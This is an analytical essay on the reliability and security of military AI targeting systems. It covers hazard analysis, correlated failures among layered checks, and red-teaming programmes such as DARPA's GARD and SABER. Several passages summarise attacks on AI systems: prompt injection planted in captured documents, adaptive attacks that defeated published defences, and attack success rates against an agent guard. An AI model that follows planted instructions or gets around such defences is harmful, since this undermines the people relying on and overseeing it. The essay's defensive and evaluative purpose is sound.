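Google tried STPA on the reliability of its own services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if removed early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). That judgement was made in hindsight, but the work took little staff time. The method has also been used on military systems. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) cites a 2006 paper on a system-theoretic safety assessment of the US Ballistic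 Missile Defense System.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely each failure is, and analysts can miss causes. To reduce such omissions, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for the scenarios so that reviewers can look for gaps. No hazard analysis of Maven appears to be public.

### Why adding checks disappoints

An army could respond to the approval of the bus by adding a second check. If each check misses 10 per cent of wrong nominations and the misses are independent, only 1 per cent will get past both (0.1 × 0.1).

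Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an old target record that both checks consult. That cause defeats both checks in 2 per cent of cases. Each check also misses another 8 per cent for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide only by chance:

0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 ≈ 2.6 per cent

Together, the two checks let through more than two and a half times as many errors as the simple calculation predicted. The table shows what happens if the army adds a third check with the same weakness.

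| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by two checks | Missed by three checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| A fifth | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |

If all the checks share a fifth of their misses, adding more checks cannot reduce the total miss rate below 2 per cent. Halving the misses that two checks share helps more than adding a third check, and may require only a better record. The Minab strike falls near the bottom of this table because the lawyer, the weaponeer and the no-strike list all depended on the same database entry.

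A force can measure how often two checks miss the same errors by testing them separately on the same 1,000 known errors and counting those that both miss. If each check missed 100 and the misses were independent, both would miss about ten of the same errors. A count of 26 would suggest that a fifth of each check's misses have a common cause, which engineers could look for by examining those 26 cases.

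That count applies to ordinary errors, but an attacker can search for one input that defeats every layer at once. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studies combinations of defences for language models, therefore measures them against adversaries who know the defence they face. Military testers would have to repeat the 1,000-error test with errors a red team has designed to pass both checks.

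### What counts as a different check

Two products from different suppliers may still fail together. An ordinary camera and a thermal camera respond differently to paint, but thick fog can blind both, whereas radar works through it. Two models with different designs will repeat the same mistakes if engineers trained both on pictures that one contractor mislabelled. For a vehicle detector, a separate set of images labelled by different people probably adds more diversity than a second brand of software.

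Human reviewers differ from one another more than copies of a model do. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) makes this point about AI in network defence, where one bias repeated at scale can do more damage than many people's varied biases. But reviewers lose this advantage if they see the same cropped picture or learn what a colleague decided. A second reviewer should start from a different source, such as older images or a map, and record a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's. The two reviewers also should not work under the same quota, because haste can lead both to make mistakes.

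Diverse checks disagree more often, so the army has to decide what to do when they disagree. If either of two checks can veto an attack, and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of real launchers, together they can reject up to 20 per cent. Commanders can accept that many wrongful rejections when the target is a building, but when a launcher is about to fire, they may prefer to send the disagreement to a person who has a few seconds to decide, and accept more wrong attacks.

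### Shaping what an enemy can learn

Network defenders choose the network's connections, passwords and permissions, and can change them. Lohn compares this to digging trenches before a battle, and thinks the advantage may be greater in a digital setting because defenders build the terrain themselves. He describes his assessments as preliminary and doesn't claim that defence wins overall. But defenders may be able to use this control to make an attack harder, even when nobody can remove the underlying flaw.

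Designers can store less on equipment that an enemy may capture. A drone that recognises its own targets has to carry a model, which an enemy can recover if the drone crashes without exploding. Designers can load only the target types needed for the mission, encrypt what is on board, and set the drone to erase the model when it loses contact for long enough. However, a jammed drone may then delete software it needs to finish its flight. Keeping the base model private also helps, though RAND's experiment with a simple image classifier suggests the benefit is modest. Research has also made secrecy less useful. Newer attacks need less and less knowledge of the target system, according to *GARD*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

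Defenders can also vary the model between missions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camouflage pattern defeats one model 90 per cent of the time and two others 40 per cent of the time. If the enemy can't tell which of the three is in use, the pattern works 57 per cent of the time on average. If the models are so alike that the pattern defeats the other two 85 per cent of the time, the average is 87 per cent, and rotating them achieves almost nothing even though testers still have to examine all three.

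An administrator can detect intruders with decoys, such as a false user account or a file that no real task requires. Any attempt to use one is a warning. In a targeting platform, a false target record could reach a real strike list, so decoys should stay out of the target database and contain no coordinates.

Defenders can also confine a weakness they can't remove to a place they can monitor. A language model that summarises captured documents will sometimes follow instructions planted in them. An army could run it on a separate computer, give it only the tools its task requires, and send every summary through one logged channel. The model would be just as easy to fool, but the defenders would know where to look. Lohn adds that defenders can slow suspicious actions, for example by holding a large file transfer until a person approves it. He also warns that an attacker may trick an automated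 defence system into doing harm. The monitor that isolated an application during the NGC2 exercise might be vulnerable to this, because an enemy who learned what triggers it could make it shut down a healthy application during a battle.

### Secrecy and attackers who adapt

Security engineers distrust defences that depend on secrecy, because such defences fail once the secret is out. The manager of DARPA's GARD programme argued for openness, telling MeriTalk that cryptography had improved because people were allowed to attack it. Google applies the same principle to its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes testing defences with attacks adapted to them, because tests with a fixed set of attacks tend to overstate the protection.

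The record supports this distrust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences for image and similar models and got around them by building a new attack for each. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) reported that adding randomness to training greatly weakened adaptive attacks. That would favour varying models, but the claim comes from the defence's own inventors, and the re-testing had often overturned such claims.

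These measures still have value despite both objections. A cipher's design can be public because its key is secret and easy to change. A force can similarly keep its choice of model for a mission secret and change it often, provided that the system remains tolerably safe when the enemy learns which model is in use. Keeping an unchanging flaw secret does not offer the same protection, because the flaw remains after the enemy discovers it.

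Attackers also don't always regain their full success by adapting. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents that load add-on instructions, then let the attackers revise their attacks against the finished guard. Attacks on private data succeeded 43.3 per cent of the time without the guard and 8.3 per cent with it. For attacks on the integrity of the agent's specification, the rate fell only from 53.3 to 43.3 per cent. A buyer who saw only the average would not know that integrity attacks still succeeded almost as often as before.

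### What organised red-teaming has found

Around the end of 2024, the CDAO and the non-profit group Humane Intelligence finished an exercise on chatbots in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts had three well-known language models summarise clinical notes and give medical advice. They used fictional patients and didn't know which model they were testing. The exercise produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, including demographic bias, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*.

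That is about four findings per participant, but it can't be converted into a failure rate because officials did not publish the number of attempts. They also did not name the models or say how severe the findings were, so outsiders can't tell whether a finding was a clumsy phrase or a dangerous dose. The exercise did let people who knew the work test the systems, and a clinician can notice a bad summary that a security specialist would miss. The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, and to write a playbook for other parts of the Pentagon. OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* notes that an earlier exercise, in spring 2024, paid participants a bounty.

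DARPA set up Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to counter attacks on machine perception, because existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks (DARPA, 2019). Researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies built tools that anyone can use. These include Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios, and a set of images for studying printed patches in real scenes.

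According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD's work in fiscal 2024, when the program wound down, and DARPA passed some of its tools to the CDAO. GARD produced better ways to measure how well a defence works. Whether the CDAO has used them on a fielded system is not public.

The successor programme, SABER, is meant to move such tests from the laboratory to the field. In March 2025, DARPA acknowledged in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrated attacks came from laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. The agency's programme page, *SABER*, says the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

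*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to bidders, describes two planned nine-month exercises. In the first, a red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions. The team may combine physical tricks, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. Each exercise includes experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team must consider several sensors and will receive differing amounts of information about the target, to show how much inside knowledge matters.

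Bastian scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the θ weights add up to one. The programme's targets are for R to exceed its first value by 10, 20 and 40 per cent in the later experiments. Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.6, while T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. With equal weights, R is 2. If the team later prepares the same attack faster and T falls to 0.2, R rises to 2.5. That 25 per cent gain would exceed the target for the third experiment, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Faster preparation does make an attack more dangerous, but a commander needs to see the three numbers separately.

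SABER covers only attacks that make the AI itself fail, so it excludes a hacker who just crashes the computer. It also doesn't cover language models or decision-support platforms such as Maven. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that people had focused too much on the model and should also examine sensors, data links and the development process. The partners he named include the operational test office, whose staff Hegseth cut in May 2025.

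The contracts came late. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software firm, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. A bidder's question in the FAQ identifies the ground vehicle's software as DARPA's RACER. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026), the agency declared RACER ready for military use in January 2026, before either award. If the work follows Bastian's schedule from the award dates, the ground exercise will end in the first half of 2027 and the drone exercise around the turn of 2028. No results appear to be public.

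### Settling priorities before deployment

Red teams and hazard analysts assume that designers can act on their findings. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, goes further in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that people should make their most important decisions about a targeting system at the design stage, and that last-minute human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest.

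Santoro gives the example of a white van that weak intelligence links to a threat. Under any rule, a force will sometimes spare a hostile van or attack a harmless one, and a tired operator shouldn't have to decide alone how to balance those errors, because that is a question of policy. The force could state the balance as a number. If it considers a wrong attack nine times as bad as a missed threat, it should attack only when the chance that the van is hostile exceeds 90 per cent, because at that point the expected harm of holding fire (0.9 × 1) equals the expected harm of attacking (0.1 × 9). Santoro thinks operators should watch for signs that the whole system is drifting and stop it if it is.

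He disputes the objection that combat is too novel for such rules. If a model trained on a great deal of operational data can't handle a situation, he asks, why would one person under extreme pressure do better?

The cases partly support him. In 2013 an Asiana airliner hit a sea wall at San Francisco. By Thomas's (2020) account, which he calls oversimplified, the pilot raised the nose to slow the descent, but the automatic throttle stayed at idle instead of adding power. The crew tried to climb away too late. Although they had an airspeed reading in front of them and the authority to act, they were a poor last safeguard.

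Other cases count against his argument. The Air Force's experimental program reported 90 per cent confidence when it was right about a quarter of the time. Even a carefully chosen threshold of 90 per cent would have offered no protection, because the mistake was in the program's probability estimate rather than in anyone's priorities. Commanders had decided long before the Minab strike not to attack schools, and an operator watching for drift would not have noticed one wrong record among a thousand targets. Late intervention worked at Volk Field in 1962, when an officer stopped the nuclear-armed fighters on the runway.

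Santoro rejects the idea that a person with "no more information than the system itself possesses" can reliably override it. That condition limits his argument more than he allows, because people are useful in unforeseen cases when they have information the system lacks, such as what the next unit tells them by telephone. They can also wait, which his comparison leaves out. A person who can't identify a van or building may recognise that it is unfamiliar, while a model can return a confident answer.

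Designers can decide in advance what a system does in situations they didn't foresee. They can choose a fallback mode, and they can give someone a separate source of information and the authority to stop an attack. Santoro's two levels of human control then need a third, for individual decisions that are slow enough for a person to check.

### Ranking the remedies

No force has the resources for every remedy, so forces have to compare them. Suppose the hypothetical targeting system causes 20 wrong attacks a year. The army would estimate how many of these each remedy would prevent, how much staff time it would take, and what new weakness it would create.

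| Remedy | Wrong attacks avoided a year | Staff-years needed | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the missile away when updates stop | 6 | 2 | Jamming protects real targets |
| Allow cancellation until just before impact | 4 | 2 | An intruder could cancel real attacks |
| Add radar with separately collected training data | 8 | 16 | Real targets escape when the sensors disagree |
| Rotate three models | 2 | 8 | A crew may load an untested version |
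| Add a second reviewer at the same screen | 1 | 10 | Each reviewer may leave the checking to the other |

Turning the missile away prevents three wrong attacks per staff-year, and late cancellation prevents two. Radar prevents only one every two staff-years but avoids the most harm in total. Adding a second reviewer is probably the easiest remedy to announce after a scandal, but it ranks last because both reviewers see the same picture.

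With 20 staff-years, the army could carry out the first three remedies. It shouldn't expect them to prevent all 18 wrong attacks in the table, because some remedies would prevent the same errors. If radar would have caught three of the errors that the first two remedies already prevent, the total is 15. After choosing each remedy, the army has to re-estimate how many more errors each remaining one would prevent.

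The last column can change the order. If turning the missile away also let ten enemy launchers escape a year, a commander would have to weigh the attacks from those launchers against the six mistakes avoided. Staged release would help the army find out whether ten launchers would escape each year or only one.

A remedy's value also depends on whether the harm comes from accidents or an enemy, because an enemy can adapt. A repair that stops a video feed from freezing keeps its value, but an enemy who can no longer fool the camera may set out corner reflectors to fool the radar. The army should therefore expect to lose part of the benefit of any defence against deception, and have a red team attack the repaired system before it counts that benefit in full. If two remedies look equally good, the one that also prevents accidents is the safer choice.
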